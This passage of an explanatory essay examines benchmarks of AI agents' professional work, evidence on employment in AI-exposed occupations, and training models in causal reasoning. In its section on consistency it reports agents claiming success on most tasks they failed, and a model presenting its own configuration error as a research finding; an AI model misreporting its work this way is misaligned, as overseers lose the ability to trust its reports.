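where w is the share of the model's products that are good enough. Doing a task took an expert 404 minutes on average, and reviewing a model's version took 109. GPT-5 needed less than five minutes and had a w of 39%, so the total comes to about 360 minutes. The model was 90 times as fast as the expert, but using it made her only 1.12 times as fast. With GPT-4o, which had a w of 12.5%, she would have finished sooner without any help.

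Even if the model's work were always good enough, an expert who spent 109 minutes checking each product would be only about 3.6 times as fast as she is without the model. This estimate is rough, because it ignores the rare mistake that costs a client a lot of money, but also the time firms already spend reviewing people's work. Still, a firm that wants to replace most of its experts needs a model whose work it can accept with much less checking.

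In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticize OpenAI's choice of occupations. They argue that a benchmark should cover the fields where AI matters most, not the largest parts of the economy. Their own benchmark has 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design, and GPT-6.2 Astra came first in November. Their approach is sensible for comparing the newest models, but estimating how many skilled workers AI could replace also requires information about the fields where it is weak.

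### Freelance projects that a client would accept

The 2.5% figure comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 240 projects, mostly by paying freelancers on Upwork for the instructions, input files and finished product of a past job. On average, the projects had taken people 29 hours and cost $633, though half had taken 11.5 hours or less. Trained evaluators compared each AI product with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would have accepted it as equally good.

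By February 2026, the best score had risen only to 4%, held by Claude Opus 4.6. That model is now several releases old, and GDPval's 74% dates from the same month, so neither figure measures what current models can do.

The projects explain much of the gap between the two benchmarks. Brand and Burnham describe one that required a 3D model and five animations of a pair of earbuds, and another that required an arrangement of *Singing in the Rain* for particular instruments. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required talking to the client, as well as work such as back-end programming, because evaluators had to be able to inspect the results in a web browser. The low scores are therefore stronger evidence about animators and designers than about lawyers and accountants.

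According to Brand and Burnham, the first evaluations also gave agents an hour for each project and little of the software they needed. Photoshop doesn't run on the Linux desktop that some agents used, so they had to use a weaker program. The researchers later extended the time limit and installed more software, but Opus 4.5 still scored only 4%, so these limitations were probably not the main problem.

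Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time. The evaluators may well have been careful, but the agreement rate doesn't show it. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of the products at random would agree about 95% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything.

Scores on benchmarks of office work with messier materials fall between these extremes. APEX-Agents has 480 tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, which take experts about two hours each. The agent has to find the relevant documents among files about other clients and half-finished projects. Brand and Burnham report a top score of 30% in February, again for Opus 4.6. On Agents' Last Exam, another broad test of agents, GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% of tasks and Fable 5 passed 22.8% of those it didn't refuse, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*.

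### How long a task a model can handle

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. Its researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and record how often the model completes each one. Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, and the researchers fit a curve to the results. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to 50%. A model with an eight-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person eight hours, though the model itself may need far less time.

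In METR's first results, from March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour, and the horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* estimated that the horizon was doubling roughly twice a year and predicted that it would reach about a day by the end of 2026.

A model with an eight-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people eight hours, and few employers would delegate work at those odds. METR fits a curve in which the odds of success fall by the same factor each time the task doubles in length. If the model succeeds 80% of the time on 96-minute tasks, then on this curve it reaches 95% only on tasks of about 16 minutes, and 99% only on tasks of about two minutes. The last two figures depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve, but a one-day horizon clearly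 doesn't mean that a firm can hand over a day's work without checking it.

Horizons also vary between kinds of work. Epoch AI cites a finding by METR that they are 40 to 100 times shorter when a model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. A model with a five-hour horizon for programming might then have a horizon of three to eight minutes for clicking through web pages. Agents have since improved at this. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

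### Epoch AI tries to automate its own work

OpenAI advertises "professional outputs that match industry standards" in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Epoch AI tested six models on tasks that its own staff do, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported the results in November. None of the six met Epoch's standard for employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led Epoch's index of general ability.

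Epoch had run such a test a month earlier with slightly older models. Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that the test had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and received about as much context as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch scored the results against the criteria it would expect a human employee's work to meet. A score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

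Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest score, 65%. They warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones. The models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. They did better at coding and data analysis. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style and given many examples, Fable 5.1 made one too crowded to convey its message, while a human designer produced a simple, clear chart. Epoch would have rejected or sent back any of the models' work if a person had submitted it.

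The test was in some ways harder than the job. Employees get comments on their drafts, and few new hires would meet every requirement on the first attempt. Epoch also dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch has partly automated that work. If Epoch drops each task that models master, the average score will always understate how much of the job they can do.

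Feedback doesn't always fix a bad draft, though. In February, Epoch's Anson Ho asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article for the newsletter and gave it about 40 comments over two rounds. The model fixed some problems but introduced others, and Ho decided it would be easier to rewrite the article from scratch. Opus 4.5 is much weaker than today's models, but the example shows why a draft that meets two-thirds of the requirements can save much less than two-thirds of the work.

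We can't conclude much about accountants or engineers from eleven tasks at one research organisation. A model that falls short of the full standard may also still be useful and not far behind. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges Fable 5.2 to be almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. A model that good could still fail to meet the full standard, because it may match experts on most parts of a project and spoil it with one bad part.

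### One correct answer and sixteen

Suppose that a project has ten steps, each depending on the last, and an agent gets each step right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that it gets through all ten is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

An agent that completes each step of a ten-step project correctly 95% of the time fails at about two projects in five. Checking its work well can help as much as improving the work itself. If the agent or a colleague corrects four out of five errors before the next step, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole project about 90% of the time.

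Agents have often been poor at checking their own work. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes tests of office workflows that span several applications. In one analysis, models wrongly reported success in most of the cases they failed: 72% for Claude Opus, 84% for GPT-5.4 and 91% for Gemini. If an agent with GPT-5.4's rate attempted 100 workflows and failed 40, it would report about 34 of the failures as successes. More than a third of the roughly 94 workflows it reported as finished would then be wrong. Zapier sells automation software, and these models are no longer the newest, but a manager still needs to know how often a new agent falsely reports success before relying on its reports.

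Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured consistency on much simpler problems. For *Humanity's First Exam*, they wrote 544 questions that most people can answer, typically in about a minute. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front aren't steaming. The questions come in 136 families of four. Those in a family test the same skill with small changes, such as different names or a different layout. The researchers gave each of 18 models every question six times.

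A model can score well on single tries and still be unreliable over repeated ones. If it gets five of its six answers to a question right, it scores 83% on a single try. But if we pick four of the six answers at random, the chance that all four are right is only one in three. To count as fully reliable on a family of four questions, a model has to answer each question correctly four times, for 16 correct answers in all. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% on this stricter measure.

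That is better than independent errors would produce. If every answer had a separate 3% chance of being wrong, a model would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time. The models' mistakes must therefore be concentrated in certain questions. This helps an employer who can identify the tasks a model fails and keep them away from it, as in Narayanan's example of the agent that always succeeds at 70% of tasks.

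Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier group had failed, so the exam isn't a fair sample of simple work. On the first question of each family, people were right 91% of the time, which is lower than the best models' score on a single try. Four people answered each of those questions once, so we don't know how consistent one person would be over 16 attempts. The results show that leading models still fail easy questions, but not that an employee would fail less often.

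### Why agents fail at professional work

If skilled jobs are safe because AI lacks causal understanding, agents should fail at them because they reason badly about causes. None of the published error analyses separates poor causal reasoning from other reasons for failure, such as misreading an image, losing track of earlier work, lacking a fact that nobody provided, or not checking the work. Most of them sort failures by what is wrong with the finished product.

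When experts in GDPval preferred the human's work, the most common reason was that the model hadn't fully followed the instructions. GPT-5, however, lost mainly on formatting. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review the comparisons GPT-5 had lost. The reviewers rated about 29% of these GPT-5 products bad or catastrophic, including about 3% rated catastrophic, which covers mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis. In another 23%, they thought GPT-5's version was better after all. Most of the rest were usable but weaker than the human's.

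In a comment below the article by Hong and colleagues, a reader attributes 45.6% of failures on the Remote Labor Index to work below a professional standard and 35.7% to incomplete or malformed products. We can't tell from these descriptions what caused the failures. An agent might deliver three animations instead of five because it overlooked the number, forgot it after hours of work, or couldn't get the software to run.

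Researchers can't tell from a list of faults what caused them, just as they can't tell from the hospital's records what the drug does. They learn more by changing one thing and running the same task again.

| Possible cause of failure | Change that should help | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Fuller instructions | GPT-5 did better with GDPval's full requests than with shortened ones |
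| Carelessness | An instruction to check the work | GPT-5's win rate on GDPval rose by five percentage points |
| Lost context | A full record of earlier steps | GPT-6 Astra repaired and explained more of the simulated systems in ACED |
| Poor perception | The same content as text instead of an image | These studies report no such test |
| Poor causal reasoning | A hint about what might be causing what | These studies report no such test |

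To test for carelessness, Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to turn its documents into images and look at them before submitting. The share of cases in which it did so rose from 15% to 97%, and the black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDF files disappeared completely. GPT-5 had therefore been able to see and fix some of its worst faults, but hadn't looked. The new instructions also included advice on fonts and length, which may have helped. But serious formatting errors remained in 64% of its PowerPoint files, down from 86%, and a gain of five points leaves most of its losses unexplained.

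Perception errors account for 73% of models' wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. Weak perception could matter a great deal for freelance design work and for any job in which an agent has to read a screen. But only eight of the 544 questions test causal or counterfactual reasoning, too few to show whether models are better at it than at perceptual tasks such as counting objects.

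A few failures do look like failures of causal reasoning. In Epoch's October test, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra presented this as a key finding about what those models could do, although its own setting had caused it. Raising the limit would have exposed the mistake. In Ho's February test, Opus 4.5 had to explain why forecasters had underestimated AI's progress in cybersecurity. It suggested that the field had received less public attention, which is plausible, but it gave no evidence.

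Even in these cases, it is unclear whether Astra was unable to work out that the limit explained the missing answers or never tried. Someone could find out by asking it whether anything in the set-up might have caused the missing answers. In Okumura's experiment with business advice, a similar one-sentence reminder usually worked.

Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test from a company that sells training data, gives an agent a tax question about a client called Anna, who moved out of her flat in August 2024. She wants to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. To keep up to $250,000 of the gain tax-free, she must have lived there for two of the five years before the sale. The agent correctly told her that both dates qualify, but didn't mention that she would lose the exemption if the sale slipped past the end of August 2027.

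A good adviser would have asked what would happen if the buyer pulled out, which is a question about consequences. But the agent probably could have answered it if Anna had known to ask, because it had already applied the two-year rule and finding the deadline took only simple date arithmetic. Whether we call this a lack of causal understanding or a lack of initiative, she would still need an accountant who raises such questions unprompted.

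How long these failures will protect jobs depends on their cause. If most come from misread images and unchecked work, better image processing and routine checks could make agents employable without any gain in causal understanding. Most failures in GDPval seem to be of this kind, and those in the Remote Labor Index may be similar. Causal mistakes seem more common in open-ended work, such as designing Epoch's experiments. They may also make up a growing share of the remaining failures, since Mollick finds that Fable 5.2's weaknesses are no longer simple errors or invented facts. Researchers could measure that share by rerunning failed tasks with one change at a time, such as a hint about causes, a clearer image, a fuller brief or an instruction to check the work, and counting how often each change leads to success.

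## What has happened to employment in exposed occupations

AI agents still fail at much professional work, but an employer who can use their drafts may already need fewer people. If so, employment should be falling in the most exposed occupations. Economists have looked for such a fall in payroll records, surveys and job advertisements, and they disagree about the results. They also have to estimate how many people would have held these jobs without AI, which no data set records.

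### Separating AI from interest rates

Suppose employment falls by 6% in exposed occupations and by 2% in all others. If both groups would have shrunk equally without AI, then AI reduced employment in the exposed group by four percentage points. But if higher interest rates caused the whole 2% fall in the other occupations and reduced employment in the exposed ones by three points more, then AI accounts for only one point.

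| | Exposed occupations | Other occupations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in employment | −6% | −2% | −4 points |
| Part due to interest rates | −5 points | −2 points | −3 points |
| Part left for AI | −1 point | 0 | −1 point |

Correcting for interest rates can also increase the estimate of AI's effect. Builders, for example, have little exposure to AI and lose work when borrowing is expensive. If interest rates had reduced employment in the other occupations by three points more than in the exposed ones, AI's effect would be seven points.

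American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which makes it hard to separate their effects on employment. Asking employers helps only a little. Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) quotes reports that the Federal Reserve's regional banks gathered from businesses. A staffing firm said that AI was not a factor in layoffs at some larger companies. An IT services firm had paused hiring while it considered using AI instead, so AI reduced its hiring before doing any of the work.

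### The 1.5 million missing jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the non-profit RAISE US published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. According to Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, the researchers extended the 2005 to 2019 trend in American white-collar employment to the present. On that trend there would be about 33.4 million jobs today, but there are only 31.9 million, a shortfall of 1.5 million. The researchers conclude that the shortfall comes from firms hiring fewer people rather than from layoffs.

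The shortfall is calculated by assuming that the old trend would have continued. If white-collar employment would have grown about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly after 2019 even without AI, for instance because the population is ageing, the shortfall disappears.

White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, a figure that doesn't depend on a trend estimate, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. A general slump can't explain that difference, but something that mainly affected office work could. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the reversal of heavy hiring during the pandemic as possible causes. A reversal of that hiring would explain a return to the earlier trend better than a fall to 1.5 million jobs below it.

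They also found fewer openings for beginners. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while it barely changed in the economy as a whole. RAISE US has a stake in the subject. Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*, reports that RAISE US has more than $500 million to help workers adapt to AI, and that its partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. The figures may still be right, but someone else should repeat the calculation with other trends.

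### Young workers in payroll records

Payroll records show more precisely which workers are missing. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses monthly records from ADP, an American payroll company, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample includes 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month, and the paper divides occupations into fifths by exposure.

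They found no sign of mass displacement. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by 10% in the other three. Compared with where it would be if it had grown by 10% too, employment of young workers in exposed occupations is

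1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 19% lower

Employment grew by about 10% among workers aged 35 to 49 in the same exposed occupations. The shortfall among young workers has widened since July 2025, when it was 15%. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) reported a 16% decline in an earlier version of the paper, but they adjusted that figure for changes at each firm, so it isn't comparable with the 19%.

Part of the 19% shortfall may come from counting the same people twice. Of every 100 young workers in November 2022, about 57 had exposed jobs and 43 had other jobs. By June 2026, those numbers were about 51 and 47. If the four extra people in other jobs would otherwise have found exposed ones, their move both lowered employment in exposed jobs and raised employment in the jobs used for comparison. In the extreme case, employment in other jobs would not have grown without them, and the shortfall is 11%.

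Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the gap to hiring. Since 2022, young workers have become less likely to leave their jobs in both exposed and other occupations, but firms have cut hiring more in the exposed ones. A cut in hiring reduces employment first among the young. Suppose a firm employs 40 people aged 22 to 25, ten of each age, and hires ten 22-year-olds a year to replace those who turn 26. If it hires eight a year instead, it will have 32 young workers after four years, a fall of 20%, without dismissing anyone.

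A general hiring slowdown could therefore look like an effect of AI, especially since exposed jobs more often require a degree and so recruit more people at 22 or later. The researchers checked for this in occupations that mostly don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, and found a similar gap in both.

They also used Anthropic's data on Claude conversations, which separate those in which Claude does a task for the user from those in which it helps the user do it. The researchers compared occupations on both kinds of use and on overall use. For each additional standard deviation of use in which Claude does the task, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about ten percentage points. The effect shrank steadily with age. Use in which Claude helps was associated with no clear change for the young and a gain of about two points for workers aged 41 to 49. Higher interest rates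 would not obviously produce this pattern, so it is better evidence than the 19% alone that AI is involved. Still, jobs that are easy to hand to Claude may also be easy to move abroad or to automate with older software.

### Adjusting for education and remote work

The researchers then compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, and adjusted for other differences between occupations. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the paper's standard errors.

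| Adjustment | Change in employment at ages 22–25, most exposed against least exposed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| None | −18 points | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points | −26 to −10 |
| Working from home | −15 points | −24 to −6 |
| Share of graduates | −9 points | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 points | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates make almost no difference here, unlike in the example at the start. Exposed occupations were, on average, less sensitive to interest rates than others. However, the sensitivity measure predates 2020 and mostly reflects goods production, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected offices.

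Adjusting for education changes the estimate most, and whether to do so is a causal question like the one about severity in the hospital. If graduates' jobs suffered for a reason unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, education is a confounder and nine points is the better estimate. But AI may also be best at the work done in occupations that employ many graduates. In that case, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect, and 18 points is the better estimate. We can't determine from the payroll records which is right.

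This uncertainty matters most for skilled work. In occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, employment declined, with little difference between more and less exposed occupations. The gap between them was clearer in occupations with few graduates, where it extended to workers up to age 30. Exposed jobs that can't be done from home include bank teller, receptionist and bookkeeping clerk. So the 19% doesn't measure how many junior lawyers and analysts AI has replaced.

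Other researchers blame remote work. A Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, described in the Associated Press' *Young and unemployed?* (2026), concluded that remote work made firms more reluctant to hire inexperienced people and was the main cause of higher unemployment among recent graduates. The economists Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job postings, and found that remote work accounted for much of the link between exposure to AI and employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could with the payroll records, and exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. They think the two data sets differ in some way that affects the results.

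A more serious objection is that the ADP firms are larger than average and have a higher share of workers in exposed jobs. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell 13 points behind the least exposed at these firms. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap was only two points, and the margin of error includes zero. The survey data end in 2024, so they can't show whether the gap has since grown nationally too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused.

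### Studies that find little or no effect

The Yale Budget Lab, a research centre that regularly updates its figures on AI and jobs, published an analysis on 14 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the lab found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, and no clear shift in the mix of occupations with AI's arrival.

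Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, reached a similar conclusion in July. He found that unemployment had not risen, relative to other workers, among those whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, reports that McCrory expected little change over the following year because Claude doesn't handle every task in any occupation on the government's list, and because users who know their field succeed with it more often and recover better from its mistakes. Anthropic benefits if people worry less about AI and jobs, but McCrory's conclusion also contradicts its chief executive's forecasts.

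Unemployment is a poor measure of jobs that firms never created. A graduate who wanted to be an accountant and now works in a shop isn't unemployed. American surveys classify unemployed people by their last job, so a jobless graduate who has never worked doesn't count as an unemployed accountant either.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) avoids the second problem by covering all recent graduates, whatever their occupation. It uses the government's monthly household survey for June to August 2026, when many graduates were looking for a first job. Unemployment among recent graduates had not risen significantly compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one raised the rate by nearly two points but did not change that result. However, if AI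 also reduced employment among young people without degrees, as the payroll records suggest, comparing graduates with them would hide some of AI's effect on graduates.

For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in Denmark about their use of AI chatbots. The workers were in 11 exposed occupations, including accounting, law and software development. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, and compared workers whose employers encouraged chatbots with workers whose employers did not. They found no significant effect on pay or hours in any of the occupations, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Users saved about 3% of their working time on average, which is roughly one person's work in a team of 33.

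This is good evidence that the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 changed little for people who already had jobs. It is much weaker evidence about the agents of 2026 or about people whom firms did not hire. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also point out two problems with comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't. Adopters may differ in other ways, and a firm that hasn't adopted AI may already be hiring less because it expects to adopt it.

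### How the findings fit together

A large effect on young workers would hardly show in total employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and 57% of them had exposed jobs in November 2022. The gap between the 11% fall and the 10% growth is 21 points, so the missing jobs amount to less than

10% × 57% × 21% ≈ 1.2%

of employment. Interest rates, retirements and ordinary growth can easily hide a change of that size, spread over three and a half years. The Yale result and the Stanford one could therefore both be right.

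Results also depend on the outcome measured. Like McCrory, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on automation, but they counted young people with jobs, while he looked at unemployment. Still, unemployment may have begun to change. In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, Kaymak (2026) finds that it has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. People in these occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, but they aren't losing jobs faster than others. Kaymak and McCrory may disagree because Kaymak ranks occupations by what AI can do, while McCrory uses what people automate with Claude.

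Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, estimate in *Aggregate or Structural?* how much of the overall slowdown in finding work comes from exposed occupations. They divide workers by exposure and by how steadily they have worked in the past, and track their chances of leaving unemployment from July 2023 to March 2026. These chances fell most for steady workers in highly exposed occupations, but that group accounts for at most about a third of the total decline, while less exposed workers account for roughly half.

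A small group can have the largest decline and still account for little of the overall decline. Suppose exposed workers are a fifth of the unemployed and their monthly chance of leaving unemployment falls from 40% to 30%, while everyone else's falls from 40% to 35%. The average falls by six percentage points, of which exposed workers contribute two. Borovičková and Macaluso conclude that AI is driving the difference between exposed and other workers. But the difference could also come from something else that exposed occupations share, and they report no adjustment for education or remote work.

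The measured decline can also depend on the starting date. Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, when office staff could work from home. For young workers, the most exposed fifth gained about 13 points on the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since lost about 30. The decline is therefore about 17 points when measured from 2018–2019 but 30 when measured from mid-2020, and much of that 30 came before ChatGPT existed. Starting in November 2022 gives nearly the same result as starting in 2018–2019, because the pandemic gain had gone by then. The decline continued for more than three years after November 2022, which is hard to explain as only a return to normal.

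In an analysis by the accounting firm PwC, headcount grew faster at the companies most exposed to AI, although the entry-level share of their new jobs seemed to be shrinking (Fortune, 2026). Successful firms may adopt AI sooner, so this doesn't show that AI made them grow.

Taken together, the studies make it likely that AI has reduced hiring of young people in some exposed occupations, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. There is little sign yet of experienced professionals losing their jobs, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California.

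### Have employers kept the people with judgement?

A defender of the four-line argument could cite these findings as support. Firms seem to be hiring fewer juniors, who draft and check, while keeping seniors, who decide what a problem is and what to do about it. On this reading, AI replaces people where work needs little causal judgement, and premise 2 correctly predicts whose jobs are safe.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer some support for this. They distinguish codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, from tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, and employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge. Only the pattern for experienced workers remained after the researchers adjusted for education.

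But tacit knowledge isn't the same as causal understanding. The measure of codified knowledge includes mathematics and analysing data, which an epidemiologist needs to find out whether a drug works. The measure of tacit knowledge includes resolving conflicts and coaching others. People can learn about causes from books, as Pearl conceded, and, like the saxophonist, they can master a technique without knowing why it works. The pattern fits Patel's view, that what models lack is learning on the job, at least as well as it fits Windsor's.

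The difference between age groups is also weak evidence about what AI can't do. A firm that needs fewer people at every level will often stop hiring before it dismisses anyone, so junior employment would fall first even if AI could do senior work equally well. However, starting pay rose slightly faster for older people hired into exposed jobs than for those hired into other jobs, which suggests that firms still want experience.

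None of these studies ranks occupations by how much causal judgement they require. Researchers could build such a ranking from the task descriptions in O*NET, then compare employment in junior jobs with similar exposure and education. If employment fell as much for junior epidemiologists as for junior bookkeepers, the need for causal judgement would not be protecting jobs.

### Training future experts

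Even if AI replaces only routine work, it may reduce the supply of people who can do the rest. In *The Expertise Upheaval*, Sigelman, Fuller and colleagues (2025) argue that AI helps people master some work faster but removes the entry-level tasks that used to build expertise. As a junior, the hospital's statistician may have cleaned such records, got one wrong, and learned from it to ask when the nurses recorded severity. If a model now cleans the records, her successor has to learn this some other way.

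If firms hire a fifth fewer beginners from now on, there will be about a fifth fewer people with ten years' experience in the late 2030s, unless others join later or fewer leave. The shortage would come well after 2031, so firms have little reason to act on it now. At an April event described by Stanford Accelerator for Learning (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues recommended that employers focus on developing tacit knowledge in early-career workers.

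How much this matters depends on premise 3. If models acquire causal judgement within ten years, firms may not need the experts they failed to train. If models don't, as Windsor and the Market Monetarist predict, firms will have too few experts to check a growing amount of machine work. A firm could instead train beginners by having them check agents' work and investigate its failures, but it would still have to pay for a senior colleague's time to tell them what they had missed.

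## How soon could the missing abilities arrive? Forecasts and their record

A hospital can't find out whether a patient who took a drug and recovered would have recovered without it, so a developer can't use real records to reward a model for answering such questions correctly. In a simulated hospital, the developer writes the equations and can rerun them without the drug to find the answer. In 2026 two groups of researchers used simulations to train models in causal reasoning. If the skill carries over to real cases, developers may soon give models this ability, contrary to premise 3.

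### Training on simulated causes

In *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, Chen, Chen and Lu (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 3,500 questions about randomly generated causal systems of ten variables. The model had to calculate quantities such as the average effect of a treatment, or the probability that an outcome would not have happened without its cause. When the researchers rewarded it for correct final answers, it scored 93.5% on CaLM, an existing benchmark of such calculations, up from 27% before any of this training. OpenAI's o3 scored 55%.

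The lead over o3 overstates the gain in reasoning. Chen and colleagues copied CaLM's method of making questions, so their model had trained on the same kind of problem. It had also learned to give answers to four decimal places in a fixed format, as the scoring required.

The answer key also seems to be wrong for some questions. In the paper's sample question, a variable called "appearance" has a 44% chance of being high when traffic congestion is low, and a 5% chance when congestion is high. The question is whether, in cases of low congestion, appearance would have been more likely to be high if congestion had been high. The answer should be "no", but the key has "yes". o3 got only 30% of questions of this type right, compared with 84% for average treatment effects, perhaps because it answered the question as worded. When these questions are excluded, the trained model still leads by 94%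 to 60%.

The variations on the test are more informative. When the researchers removed the instruction naming the quantity to calculate, models trained with rewards lost only about three points, while a model trained to imitate worked solutions fell from 70% to 40%. On questions that require adjusting for a confounder, as in the hospital example, the reward-trained model scored 86.5%, while DeepSeek-R1, which is almost 50 times as large, scored 41%. In the tests with correlations and graphs, Qwen could follow a causal procedure but seldom came up with one unprompted. Training with rewards seems to be a good way to fix that weakness, at least for problems like those in the training set.

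In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) tested whether the skill carries over to other subjects. They had a language model write causal systems as computer programs, adding one variable at a time. Changing a variable and running the program then gives the right answer to a causal question. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on programs whose variables had nonsense names, and tested it on new programs of that kind and on programs about medicine. An answer counted as correct only if every variable in it was right.

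| Share of questions answered correctly | Nonsense names | Medical terms |
|---|---|---|
| Small model before training | 15% | 18% |
| Small model after training | 39% | 31% |
| Newer model of similar size, without this training | 26% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45% | 61% |

The trained model gained 24 points on nonsense names but only 13 on medical terms. The newer model beat it on the medical programs without special training, so building better models in general may improve causal reasoning as much as special training does. Practice material is not scarce, though. A larger model improved about as much when trained on programs it had written itself as when trained on programs written by GPT-5, and Astorga and colleagues saw that gains did not level off as they added data.

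Both groups gave their models a description of the causal system, which an analyst with a spreadsheet doesn't have. Developers could simulate the earlier stages of the work too. In ACED, an agent has to repair failing greenhouses without being told the causes, and a program scores each repair, so an agent could practise on thousands of them. The loss of skill outside the training material is a harder problem. To prepare a model for real hospitals, a developer has to simulate one realistically, and nobody knows all the equations that describe a hospital.

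### Learning after release

Such training also ends before a model starts work, so it doesn't give the model the ability to learn a job while doing it, which Patel considers most important. Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution to this problem by the end of 2026.

Patel expects automated AI research to find the solution, partly because of evidence from inside the companies. He reports that METR spent three months at Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-defined tasks as a year earlier, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. According to Anthropic, Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

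One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that AI can improve a score only after someone has defined one that the AI can't game, and that defining it is most of the work. Patel replied that good scores for general learning ability exist, such as how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen, or whether a system trained only on material from before 1700 could work out general relativity. These would also be good tests of causal understanding, because pressing a button in a new game to see what it does is an experiment, and no text from before 1700 contains Einstein's answer.

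Patel also points out that advances in AI tend to spread. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and reasoning models began with school mathematics and simple programming. But his own example of the video editor suggests that advances spread unevenly.

Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, accepts much of this but draws a different conclusion. He thinks models will surpass people within a few years at the engineering involved in training AI on large numbers of chips. This will make experiments much easier, but he doesn't expect the resulting models to be dramatically different in nature. The evidence on AI research partly supports both men. Models have improved quickly on TasteVal, but Epoch AI's test suggests they are still poor at inventing new methods. If learning on the job needs a new method, faster experiments may not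 be enough.

### Forecasts of ability

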